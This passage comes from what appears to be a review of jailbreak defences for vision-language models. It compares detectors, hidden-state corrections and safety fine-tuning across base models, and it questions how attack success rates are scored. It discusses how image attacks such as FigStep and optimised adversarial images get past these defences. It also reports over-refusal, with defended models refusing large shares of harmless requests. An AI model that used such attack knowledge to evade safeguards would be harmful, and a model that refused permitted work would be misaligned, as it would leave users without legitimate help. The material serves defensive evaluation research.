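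The Immune paper concludes that judging each answer as it forms handles unfamiliar attacks better than training in advance. Immune's advantage could also come from applying the same preferences more strongly than DPO training does, much as CoCA amplifies a prompt. If so, heavier DPO training might close part of the gap. The paper's measurements are weak evidence against this explanation, because on ordinary questions Immune's token probabilities stayed slightly closer to the original model's than the DPO model's did.

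### Noise, and detection without correction

RESTA, which Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino present in *Directional Embedding Smoothing for Robust Vision Language Models*, adds noise to the text and visual embeddings of the input, on much the same reasoning as JailGuard. It doesn't estimate a refusal direction. It runs the model on several noisy copies of the input, selects the most common next token across them, and continues every copy from that token.

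The kind of noise matters. Ordinary noise changes every number in an embedding e independently and can turn it in any direction. RESTA's directional noise only makes the embedding longer or shorter:

new embedding = e + z·e / ‖e‖

where z is a random number centred on zero. For e = (3, 4), which has length 5, z = 0.5 gives (3.3, 4.4). The embedding still points the same way, which probably preserves most of its meaning. Directional noise gave a better balance of safety and utility than ordinary noise on both models that the team tested. It lowered the attack success rate on JailBreakV-28K from 50.1% to 25.9% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 56.3% to 28.5% on Gemma-3-4B. ScienceQA accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points. A defence that still lets through a quarter of attacks is better suited to supporting others than to working alone.

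**HiddenDetect** reads the hidden states and leaves them unchanged. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, collect words that are typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "unable", and represent them as a vector r with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. At each layer l, they convert the last token's hidden state into a score for every word, as the model itself does after its final layer, and compute

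F_l = cos(h_l, r)

where h_l is the vector of word scores. A high F_l means that the model is leaning towards a refusal at that layer, whatever it goes on to write. A few known examples show which layers separate harmful from harmless requests better than the last one does. HiddenDetect adds up F_l over that range of layers and flags the request if the total exceeds a threshold.

The layers differ because the signal fades towards the end of the network. Jiang, Gao and colleagues found that it was strongest in the middle layers and weaker near the end, where the model selects its words. In jailbreaks the signal was weaker throughout and peaked later. It peaked later still when the attack included a generated image, and attacks with later peaks succeeded more often. This fits the view that the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse, although a request can also raise the score just by resembling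 ones that the model refuses.

On LLaVA, HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 on FigStep's images, compared with 0.859 and 0.715 for JailGuard. HiddenDetect scored lower on Qwen-VL, at 0.910 and 0.764, but still beat the other detectors. JailGuard did far worse on both benchmarks in the JailDAM comparison, so these figures are better for ranking detectors within one study than for predicting how many attacks a detector would catch elsewhere.

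## Whether a defence carries over to other base models

Researchers usually test a new defence on a few models, nearly always including LLaVA-1.5. A developer with a different base model has to retrain it on the safety data, reset a detector's threshold or recalculate a direction. The defence may then perform much better or worse than in the published results. Two studies test this directly. One runs four defences on six older models, and the other corrects the hidden states of five models in several ways.

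### Four defences on six older models

*MMJ-Bench* (AAAI 2025) tests six open models from 2023 or early 2024: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP and two sizes of MiniGPT-4. It uses 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and eight attack settings. Three are generation-based (FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and HADES) and five are optimisation-based (ImgJP, AttackVLM and VisualAdv at three strengths).

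The comparison covers one training-time defence, VLGuard, and three inference-time defences, JailGuard, CIDER and AdaShield-A. JailGuard and CIDER only detect attacks, so the team had the model refuse any input these two flagged. HarmBench's classifier scored the answers.

VLGuard cut the attack success rate (ASR) of every attack to zero on both LLaVA models but had little effect on Qwen-VL, where FigStep's ASR fell only from 42% to 33% and MM-SafetyBench's from 27% to 25%. Averaged over the eight settings, ASR fell from 49.7% to 0 on LLaVA-1.5, from 28.9% to 2.7% on MiniGPT-4-7B, and from 16.7% to 12.7% on Qwen-VL.

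The FigStep results show how much the defences' ranking depends on the base model. A dash marks a combination the team did not test.

| Base model | No defence | VLGuard | JailGuard | AdaShield-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.5% | 0% | 38.5% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 26.5% | 0% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Qwen-VL | 42.0% | 33.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| InstructBLIP | 14.0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 1.7% |
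| MiniGPT-4-13B | 11.5% | – | 1.0% | 2.9% |

VLGuard looks far better than JailGuard on LLaVA-1.5, but JailGuard looks better on Qwen-VL. AdaShield-A is the only one of the three that worked well against FigStep on every model.

MMJ-Bench doesn't explain why VLGuard failed on Qwen-VL. The study trained each model for one pass over the data with its official script and mixed in 5,000 ordinary examples from the training sets of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Settings that suit LLaVA may have been too light for Qwen-VL. If so, the recipe might still work on Qwen-VL, but a developer would have to tune the published settings first.

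VLGuard's 0% success rates for optimisation-based attacks on LLaVA also need some care, because the team computed the attack images on other models, using MiniGPT-4 for VisualAdv and three models of the MiniGPT family for ImgJP. When Yin, Cao and colleagues computed ImgJP images directly against the VLGuard-tuned LLaVA models, the attack succeeded 62% of the time.

The computed pixels may have had little effect on undefended LLaVA-1.5. The model gave harmful answers between 48% and 59% of the time with the reused images, but Liu, Shang and colleagues got unsafe answers from it at least as often with ordinary, harmless images. MMJ-Bench doesn't include a comparison with an ordinary image.

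### What the grid leaves out

Four defences, eight attack settings and six models make 192 combinations, and MMJ-Bench has results for 122 of them.

| Defence | Combinations tested, of 48 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 32 | InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4-13B |
| JailGuard | 48 | Nothing |
| CIDER | 24 | The three generation-based attacks, and AttackVLM |
| AdaShield-A | 18 | The five optimisation-based settings |

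The paper explains some of the gaps. The team did not test VLGuard on InstructBLIP because InstructBLIP has no official script for further training. It ran AdaShield-A and CIDER only on the kind of attack each was built for. The paper gives no reason for leaving out VLGuard on MiniGPT-4-13B or CIDER on AttackVLM.

As a result, AdaShield-A and CIDER are never tested against the same attack, so their averages cover different attacks. The samples may also differ. CIDER's rates are all multiples of 1/160 and AdaShield-A's of 1/175, which suggests that the team ran each defence on only part of the 200 requests.

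CIDER's results varied between models even on the attacks it was built for. Against VisualAdv at its middle strength, it cut the attack success rate from 51% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5 but only from 44% to 31% on MiniGPT-4-13B.

### The effect on ordinary questions

The developers also ran MM-Vet with each defence in place. The scores below are out of 100.

| Base model | No defence | VLGuard | JailGuard | CIDER | AdaShield-A |
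|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31 | 31 | 29 | 19 | 15 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 31 | 33 | 30 | 26 | 37 |
| Qwen-VL | 49 | 50 | 25 | 29 | 50 |
| InstructBLIP | 26 | – | 18 | 13 | 30 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 23 | 20 | 4 | 13 | 20 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 20 | – | 5 | 16 | 25 |

JailGuard succeeded against FigStep on Qwen-VL, but the model's MM-Vet score fell from 49 to 25, probably because the detector also flagged a large share of the harmless questions. The two MiniGPT-4 models were left with almost no ability to answer ordinary questions, although the JailGuard paper reports false alarms on only about one in five harmless inputs for MiniGPT-4. MMJ-Bench's version of JailGuard rotates the image by up to 180 degrees, which could easily change the answer to a question about printed text or an object's position.

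The paper describes the effect of VLGuard and AdaShield-A on utility as minimal to positive. That is fair for VLGuard but not for AdaShield-A on LLaVA-1.5, where the utility score fell from 31 to 15. On the closely related LLaVA-1.6, the same defence raised the score from 31 to 37. AdaShield's developers found changes of about a point. Anyone who adopts AdaShield-A would therefore have to measure utility again on their model, even if it is only one version away from a tested one.

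### Weak vision can pass for safety

A low ASR on a new base model may be unrelated to a defence or to the model's safety. FigStep rarely worked on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. The MMJ-Bench team read the answers and found that InstructBLIP just repeated the words in the picture, while MiniGPT-4 responded as if asked to draw an image and apologised that it could only write text. A scorer that looks for stock refusal phrases could easily count that apology as a refusal.

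The measured attack success rate also depends on the scorer. GPT-4 judged 54% of FigStep attacks on InstructBLIP successful, against 14% for the HarmBench classifier. The developers suggest that GPT-4 counts any harmful description as harmful, while the classifier checks for an answer to the request. Across all six models, FigStep's success rate was 52% under GPT-4 and 25% under the classifier, but ImgJP's rates were much closer, at 46% and 42%.

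A test on a weak model gives limited evidence about a defence. On MiniGPT-4-7B, no defence could lower FigStep's success rate by more than 6 percentage points, because the model already misunderstood most of the attacks. A successor that reads images better could have a much higher rate with the same safety training. Qwen-VL had the best MM-Vet score of the six models and was the second most vulnerable to FigStep, but each optimisation-based attack succeeded on it at most 13% of the time.

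### One correction on five models

MMJ-Bench doesn't include any defence that changes hidden states. Yin, Bodin and colleagues audited such defences in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (July 2026). They intervened at an early, a middle and a late layer in each of five models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B), giving 15 combinations of model and layer.

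The subtraction methods share the formula h − α·s·u, but they differ in both the direction u and the amount they subtract. Comparing the complete methods therefore can't isolate the effect of the direction. The audit sets α to 1 and s to the length of the shift that a harmless image causes for the given request, so that only u differs.

The team compared three directions with a random one:

- The image shift is the average direction in which a harmless image moves the hidden state.
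- The ShiftDC-like direction is the average shift from attack images minus the average shift from harmless ones.
- The CMRM-like direction is the average difference between text requests that the model refused and text requests that it answered.

They also tried a typed instruction to ignore the image, which doesn't touch the hidden states.

The attack prompts came from FigStep, HADES, JailBreakV and MM-SafetyBench. The team kept only requests that the model had refused as text, so the refusal rate without the image is 100% by construction. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase.

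LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 15.9% of 63 attack prompts when the image was present. Subtracting the image shift at the middle layer raised this to 61.9%, restoring a little over half of the refusals lost when the image was added. Subtracting a shift of the same size in a random direction left the rate at 15.9%, so the gain came from the direction of the image shift rather than from disturbing the model in general.

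The image shift beat the random direction by a statistically clear margin in 13 of the 15 combinations. Both exceptions were at early layers, in LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2-VL-2B. Under a stricter threshold that accounts for running 15 tests, the margin is clear in 11 combinations, and all four exceptions are at early layers. The gains grew with depth in every model, from 6–29 points at the early layer to 54–79 points at the late one. A developer who recalculates the image shift and applies it late in the network can thus expect some effect on any of these five models.

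In the audit, harmless images and attack images moved the hidden states in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 in all 15 combinations. This supports Liu, Shang and colleagues' explanation of why images weaken refusal, which is that much of the shift comes from the presence of an image, whatever it shows.

### A different winner in each family

Yin, Bodin and colleagues measured how many refusals each method restored and how much it lowered accuracy on MMBench. A method is on the Pareto front for a given model and layer if no other method restores more refusals with the same or a smaller drop in accuracy. Several methods can be on the front at once. The table gives the number of layers at which each method was on the front.

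| Models | Layers | Instruction | Image shift | ShiftDC-like | CMRM-like | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 15 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The typed instruction has the highest count, but no method leads on every model. The team recommends the image shift or the ShiftDC-like direction for LLaVA-1.5, the instruction for Qwen2.5-VL, and the ShiftDC-like direction for Qwen2-VL-2B. For Pixtral, they prefer the image shift because the instruction lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

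These recommendations rest on small samples. Each refusal rate comes from 47 to 65 prompts, and each accuracy figure comes from 98 questions about Chinese culture, so one question changes accuracy by about a point. The random direction reached the front twice on Pixtral because it appeared to raise accuracy by 3 to 4 points, which is almost certainly chance. In a repeat of the accuracy test with 190 English questions, the instruction did not lower Pixtral's accuracy, while the image shift lowered it by up to 2.6 points. On those figures, the instruction would beat the image shift at all three Pixtral layers.

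The instruction's effect also depends heavily on its wording. The count of nine appears to be based on an emphatic version worded as a critical system message. On Pixtral, this version raised refusal by 52 to 63 points, while a plain request to ignore the image changed it by at most 4 points. On Qwen2.5-VL, the plain wording worked at least as well as the emphatic one. On LLaVA-1.5, the plain wording slightly lowered refusal.

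The audit is better evidence about kinds of direction than about the published defences. Yin, Bodin and colleagues acknowledge that they reproduce the directions without the rest of each method, and they gave every direction the same strength. CMRM itself uses the shift from a blank image, which is closer to what the audit calls the image shift, and ShiftDC takes its direction from text requests. The CMRM-like direction performed poorly, but that is not good evidence against CMRM.

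Refusal also depends on the strength of the defence, meaning how much of the image shift it subtracts, which the audit kept fixed. In a separate test with 40 prompts on LLaVA-1.5-7B, doubling the strength raised the refusal rate from 32.5% to 72.5%. The best strength may well differ between models, and the audit did not search for it.

### Moving a direction between models

LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B both have hidden states of 5,120 numbers, so a direction found in one can be subtracted from the hidden states of the other. Yin, Bodin and colleagues tried this at three layers, from LLaVA to Pixtral and from Pixtral to LLaVA, with 20 prompts each time.

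The direction that raised refusal in one model did not raise it in the other. On Pixtral, the model's own direction raised refusal from 15–30% to 70–90%, but LLaVA's direction lowered it to 0–15%. On LLaVA, the model's own direction raised refusal to 45–55%, while Pixtral's direction left it at 40% at every layer. The two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.04.

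Nothing makes two separately trained networks store the same information in the same positions, so the 2,000th number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the 2,000th in the other's. A direction copied between them would be close to random even if both models represented images in the same way. The test therefore shows only that developers can't share the vector. They may still be able to share the procedure for finding it, and the 13 successes out of 15 are encouraging.

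Finding the direction again for another model also takes little data or compute. The image shift needs 50 to 97 prompts with harmless images, a few minutes on one GPU, and no examples of attacks. Wei and colleagues likewise calculate JRS-Rem's direction separately for each model, from 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports refusal rates for newer models than those in the audit: Gemma 3, Molmo2, InternVL3.5, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5.

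### How large the gains really are

The size of the effect in the audit is much less certain than its existence. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same correction at the same layer reached the headline figure of 61.9% in a dedicated test but only 34.9% in the run that compared the methods. The team attributes the lower figure to that run mixing the prompts used to find the direction with new ones, but this would normally make a method look better. Across all 15 combinations, the mean gain from the image shift was 41 points in the dedicated test and 22 in the comparison.

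The mean gain shrank further, from 41 points to 8, when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rather than a list of phrases was used to score the answers. The Llama scorer also counted evasive answers and soft refusals as refusals, so by its labels the models already refused between 81% and 95% of the attack prompts without any defence. If its labels are right, the correction mostly turned evasive answers into explicit refusals. However, the two scorers agreed on only 43% of the labels, so at least one of them is unreliable here. The image shift still beat the random direction in 13 of 15 combinations under the Llama scorer.

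The audit also assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt. Someone who knew the direction could look for an image that weakens refusal while moving the hidden state along it as little as possible. Yin, Bodin and colleagues leave that test to future work.

### Retraining newer models

MMJ-Bench retrained only models from 2023 and early 2024, and the audit retrained none. The limited evidence on newer models comes mainly from papers that use VLGuard as a baseline for their own method. Researchers have some incentive to tune their own method more carefully than a baseline, so the drawbacks these papers report for VLGuard may be larger than they would be with careful tuning.

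Yang and colleagues retrained four models on VLGuard and tested them on FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and attacks from SPA-VL. *Safe in Its Own Words* covers LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision, which reason before they answer. *SafeGRPO* (2025) covers the reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL and grades the safety of each answer instead of counting successful attacks, so higher scores are better.

| Base model | Attack test | Before VLGuard | After | Harmless requests refused, before | After |
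|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mean ASR, three benchmarks | 42.1% | 16.0% | – | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Mean ASR, three benchmarks | 38.8% | 14.4% | – | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | FigStep ASR | 81.2% | 0% | 30.7% | 93.2% |
| R1-OneVision | FigStep ASR | 69.8% | 0% | 33.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | FigStep safety score, of 100 | 84.4 | 97.3 | 21.0% | 95.0% |

VLGuard's protection seems to carry over to other base models. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it cut the mean ASR by 60% to 65% on every model, from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen3-VL. *EVA* (2026) reports an ASR of 1.8% for InternVL3.5-8B after two hours of VLGuard training. The failure on the original Qwen-VL therefore doesn't extend to its successors, at least with these training settings.

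The ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones carries over less reliably. The papers disagree about over-refusal partly because they used different tests. Yang and colleagues counted refusals on MM-Vet, whose questions are plainly ordinary. The other two papers used MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that look sensitive, and *Safe in Its Own Words* averaged its MOSSBench results with those from a similar benchmark. A model that refuses based on surface cues would do well on MM-Vet and badly on MOSSBench.

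Whether a model reasons before answering may also matter. The three worst results are all for models that do, and VLGuard's example answers contain no reasoning. No study in the table ran the same over-refusal test on the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of one model, so the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Training settings probably explain some of the damage to general ability. *SafeGRPO* updated all the weights in its VLGuard test, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's average score on five ordinary benchmarks fell from 78.0 to 16.9, while its ScienceQA score fell from 91.9 to 5.6. The paper attributes this partly to the model no longer giving its answers in the expected format. *Safe in Its Own Words* used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and LLaVA-CoT's average over five ordinary tests fell only from 61.5 to 60.3.

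*SafeGRPO* also tests ECSO, an inference-time method. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, ECSO raised the FigStep score from 84.4 to 92.4, a somewhat smaller gain than VLGuard's. Refusals on MOSSBench rose only from 21% to 26%, and general ability stayed the same. ECSO therefore carried over to this model more easily than VLGuard did.

### Recipes that adapt to the base model

Newer training methods try to avoid over-refusal by having the base model generate some of the training data. *Safe in Its Own Words* argues that a base model trained on another model's answers learns that model's style and threshold for refusing. Its method, SGSA, has the base model write safe reasoning and then a refusal, with separate guidance for each step.

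The fairest comparison is with Think-in-Safety, which trains on safety reasoning written by a stronger model, because both methods used the same requests. Over-refusal was lower with SGSA than with Think-in-Safety on both LLaVA-CoT (55.9% vs. 71.7%) and R1-OneVision (58.7% vs. 69.5%). Mean ASR on LLaVA-CoT was also lower (1.7% vs. 2.8%). However, over-refusal with SGSA was still far above the original models' 31% and 33%, and SGSA needs prompts written for each base model.

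In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) got a better balance on Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B. They asked each base model harmless questions, kept the correct answers and mixed them with refusals of harmful requests. Over-refusal on MOSSBench rose from 15.3% to 24.7% on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 2.3% to 13.0% on VisionReasoner-7B.

They also found that a trained refusal can fail to carry over from one output format to another within a single model. They studied visual grounding, in which the model answers with a point or a box on the image, for example to tell a robot what to pick up. The original Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of harmful requests from one benchmark when asked for a written answer, but only 9.7% when asked for a box. Training only on refusals of written questions raised the refusal rate for written answers to 86.5% but lowered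 the rate for boxes to 1.8%. Adding refusals of requests for boxes raised the rate for boxes to 96.5%. Developers therefore can't assume that refusals will extend to output formats missing from the safety data.

Safety training also seems to help little with risks other than jailbreaks. In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested 195 everyday conversations in which a harmless request becomes dangerous because of an earlier event, such as reusing a chopping board after cutting raw chicken. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct handled 2.9% of them safely, and 1.9% after VLGuard training. SafeGRPO, which uses reinforcement learning, raised the rate to 4.3% on the Instruct version but lowered it from 6.2% to 5.1% on the Thinking version, although its developers had built it on Thinking models. These changes amount to two or three conversations, so they may be chance. The best defence was EchoSafe,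 an inference-time method that gives the model lessons from earlier cases, which reached 13.0% on the Thinking version. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 92.7% without any added defence, so the base model mattered far more here than the defence.

Most of this evidence concerns VLGuard and Think-in-Safety, which both train models on written examples. It does not show whether SPA-VL's preference training, text-only unlearning or SafeMLLM's adversarial training would work as well on models from 2025 and 2026 as they did on LLaVA-1.5. The tests on newer models also relied mainly on ready-made attacks. None of them used new adversarial images optimised against the retrained weights, the kind of attack that VLGuard failed to stop on LLaVA.

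## Whether a low attack success rate shows that a model is safe

Several defences bring the attack success rate (ASR) to zero or close to it. A model can get this result because it has learned to recognise harmful requests, because it refuses nearly everything, or because the scorer mistakes its harmful answers for refusals. Weak vision can have the same effect, as it did when InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 misunderstood FigStep's images. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need to test the model on harmless requests and read its answers closely.

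### Easy to attack and easy to defend

In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) questioned whether a low attack success rate (ASR) shows that a model is safe, after noticing that attacks and defences both had excellent published results. It is odd that models so easy to attack should also be easy to defend. The researchers ran four sets of attacks on six open VLMs released between December 2023 and August 2024. The ASR ranged from 60% to 87% on MM-SafetyBench and from 32% to 66% on FigStep. Yet VLGuard training had already stopped FigStep completely on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and AdaShield-A had cut FigStep's ASR from 96% to zero on MiniGPT-v2.

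To explain why the attacks work, Guo and colleagues compared three LLaVA models with the language models they are built on. They used harmless VLGuard images, each paired with one harmful and one harmless instruction, and plotted the final-layer hidden states averaged over all tokens. In the original language models, the harmful and harmless instructions were clearly separated. The VLMs mostly kept this separation when given only the text, but the two groups overlapped when the image was included. Guo and colleagues conclude that the attacks work because images weaken the safeguards, not because the models forgot them during visual training.

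Averaging the hidden states probably exaggerates the overlap. In LLaVA the image comes before the instruction, and each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so the visual tokens have the same states whichever instruction follows. With LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens and a 20-token instruction, about 97% of the states in the average are identical for the harmful and harmless versions. The two averages would therefore be nearly the same even if the model distinguished the instructions perfectly. Wei and colleagues' classifiers, which did not rely on such averages, separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly.

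Guo and colleagues attribute the defences' success to "over-prudence", a tendency to refuse harmless requests. Models fine-tuned on VLGuard and models given AdaShield's fixed safety prompt often refused harmless requests to describe an image. However, the low attack success rates that Guo and colleagues quote for AdaShield come from its adaptive version, which may refuse fewer harmless requests.

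LLM-Pipeline is a very simple defence in which a text-only language model reads the typed instruction, and the VLM answers only if that model accepts it. Llama-3.1-8B alone had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.7% on VLSafe, which pairs harmful typed requests with ordinary photographs, and 26.2% on FigStep. Adding a prompt that warned about the relevant kind of harm, such as illegal activities, lowered the FigStep rate to 7.6%, but a deployed filter wouldn't know the kind of harm in advance. The defence is also less effective when the harm is in the picture. On MM-SafetyBench images that combine a scene with printed text, Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 80.1% without the warning, and 47.0% when another model supplied a caption.

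On VLGuard's harmless images, LLM-Pipeline, an off-the-shelf text filter, gave LLaVA-1.5 a better balance of safety and helpfulness than post-hoc VLGuard tuning. Some of the supposedly harmful instructions it let through seemed to pose little risk. Guo and colleagues argue that if such a filter does this well, good results on these benchmarks are weak evidence that more sophisticated defences work. They don't present LLM-Pipeline as a better defence.

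### Recognising harm or refusing more of everything

A defence can lower the ASR by making a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or just more willing to refuse. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, measure the two separately with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Then

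d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The separation d′ is higher when the model better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and the threshold c is lower when it refuses more overall. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has d′ = 2 and c = 0. If those refusal rates rise to 97.7% and 50%, d′ is still 2 but c drops to −1. The share of harmful requests the model answers falls from 16% to 2.3%, although it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones no better than before.

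The team applied these measures to 17 open VLMs, using 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, all from OR-Bench, a text benchmark. They sent each request with and without a blank white image. The models included two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Zong and colleagues released, one trained on cleaned data without VLGuard and one with VLGuard mixed in. The results below are for requests with the blank image.

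| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Separation d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no VLGuard | 70.7% | 4.8% | 1.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLGuard | 4.6% | 71.9% | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.5% | 15.6% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 77.6% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 6.6% | 27.8% | 2.1 |

The VLGuard version answered far fewer harmful requests, but it was no better at separating them from harmless ones. On this test, essentially all of the improvement came from refusing more requests of both kinds. Gemma-3-12B answered only slightly more harmful requests than the VLGuard model and refused about a fifth as many harmless ones. Someone who saw only how many harmful requests each model answered would think the two were about equally good.

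The test puts VLGuard at a disadvantage in two ways. OR-Bench's harmless requests are ones that language models tend to refuse by mistake, so most users would see fewer refusals. The harm is also entirely in the text, whereas VLGuard's training data includes many harmful pictures, which the model may have become better at recognising. Still, the result fits Chen, Yao and colleagues' finding that VLGuard-tuned models rely on surface cues such as the first word.

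*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats each response as a choice between refusing and complying. One of the two mechanisms it identifies, "safety shift", raises refusal rates.

The blank image also changed how often the models refused. It clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22 model settings (counting reasoning modes separately), making ten stricter and seven more permissive. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests as text and 74.1% with the blank image. Pixtral-12B became more permissive, answering 76.2% of the harmful requests with the image, up from 51.8%. In all 14 settings where the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests both changed clearly, they moved in the same direction.

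Ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect as a blank image, but filler text of the same length did not reproduce that effect in 11 of 15 settings. A fair test of an image attack therefore needs a blank-image control, because the mere presence of an image could partly explain why an attack appears to work on Pixtral and why the same attack appears weak on Qwen3-VL-2B.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues say their results contradict Li and colleagues, who concluded that refusal depends mainly on the typed query. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of requests. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct already refused 96.9% of harmful requests as text, so adding a blank image could raise that rate only slightly, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 50.3% to 77.6%. An image has little room to change the refusal rate when a model almost always refuses or almost always answers. Five of the ten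 models Li and colleagues tested almost always refused the plainly harmful queries, and refusal rates for the harmless queries were below 7% without an image.

### Harmless requests about harmful pictures

OR-Bench measures over-refusal of text requests, but a VLM can also refuse because of the image. The open models that Li and colleagues tested did so in a minority of cases, but earlier commercial models could be much more cautious. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) asked nine models to judge whether combinations of images and text were safe. GPT-4V labelled 59.9% of the harmless combinations unsafe, yet it still labelled 36.1% of the unsafe ones safe.

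*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 VLMs with one request, "Describe the image." The images contained printed instructions, 1,200 of them harmful and 1,200 harmless rewrites with the same structure. The ideal response to a harmful instruction, which the paper calls safe completion, describes the image and warns about the content without repeating dangerous details.

| Model | Refused, harmless text | Refused, harmful text | Safe completion, harmful text |
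|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 20.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Nearly all the models described harmless text without trouble. With harmful text, most either refused outright or described it without a warning. GPT-5-Nano had the highest safe-completion rate, at 12.9%.

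The refusal column is easy to misread because an answer can count as both a refusal and a safe completion, as all the human answers that Ren and colleagues used for comparison do. Most of GPT-5-Nano's "refusals" were therefore probably careful descriptions, while almost all of GPT-4.1's were plain refusals. The harm at stake is also small, since a model that reads out a printed request for a dangerous recipe has not supplied the recipe.

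*VSCBench* (2025) tested eleven VLMs for two kinds of error, complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and found serious problems with both. Some of the four remedies it tried corrected the balance between refusing and complying but made the models less useful in general.

### How often scorers agree

All of these rates depend on a scorer. Raw agreement between two scorers can be misleading when most answers belong to one class. If each scorer labels 90% of answers safe at random, the two agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

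κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and the two random scorers would get about 0.

Guo and colleagues compared the two usual kinds of scorer, a list of refusal phrases and a language model, and found that their agreement, measured by kappa, was often no better than chance. A ranking of defences could therefore change with the scorer. In one of their own tests, adding captions should have helped Qwen2.5-14B detect VLGuard's harmful instructions about harmless images, but its measured attack success rate rose from 11.1% to 79.9%. When they read the answers, they found that the model often declined without using any of the listed phrases.

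They also showed that checking responses against a phrase list can easily give misleading results. When they told three VLMs to add an apology such as "I'm sorry" after answering, FigStep's measured ASR fell almost to zero, which made the instruction look like an excellent defence. The measured refusal rate on MM-Vet's harmless questions rose from zero to nearly 100%, but accuracy dropped only slightly for InternVL2 and modestly for the other two models, so the models were still answering the questions.

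Agreement between language models can be much higher. In the blank-image study, two models labelled 85,927 answers with the same three-class rubric and agreed 95.3% of the time on whether the tested model had refused. Their estimates of how far the blank image moved each tested model's threshold had a correlation of 0.99. This shows that the measurements are consistent, but both scorers could still be making the same mistakes.

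### An audit of refusal words

In *Auditing Inference-Time Defense Evaluation for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) re-examined their earlier comparison of three defences on seven safety benchmarks. The first version of the paper, which had a different title, reported that combining the defences made all eight models refuse 97% to 100% of harmless requests. The August 2026 version, retitled *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, withdraws that finding.

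The defences were simplified versions of published ones. The first was a fixed safety prompt modelled on AdaShield. The second, modelled on RapGuard, prompted the model to reason about whether the request was safe before answering. The third, modelled on SmoothVLM, added random noise to five copies of the image and took a majority vote, instead of using SmoothVLM's masking procedure. The results therefore don't show how well the published methods work.

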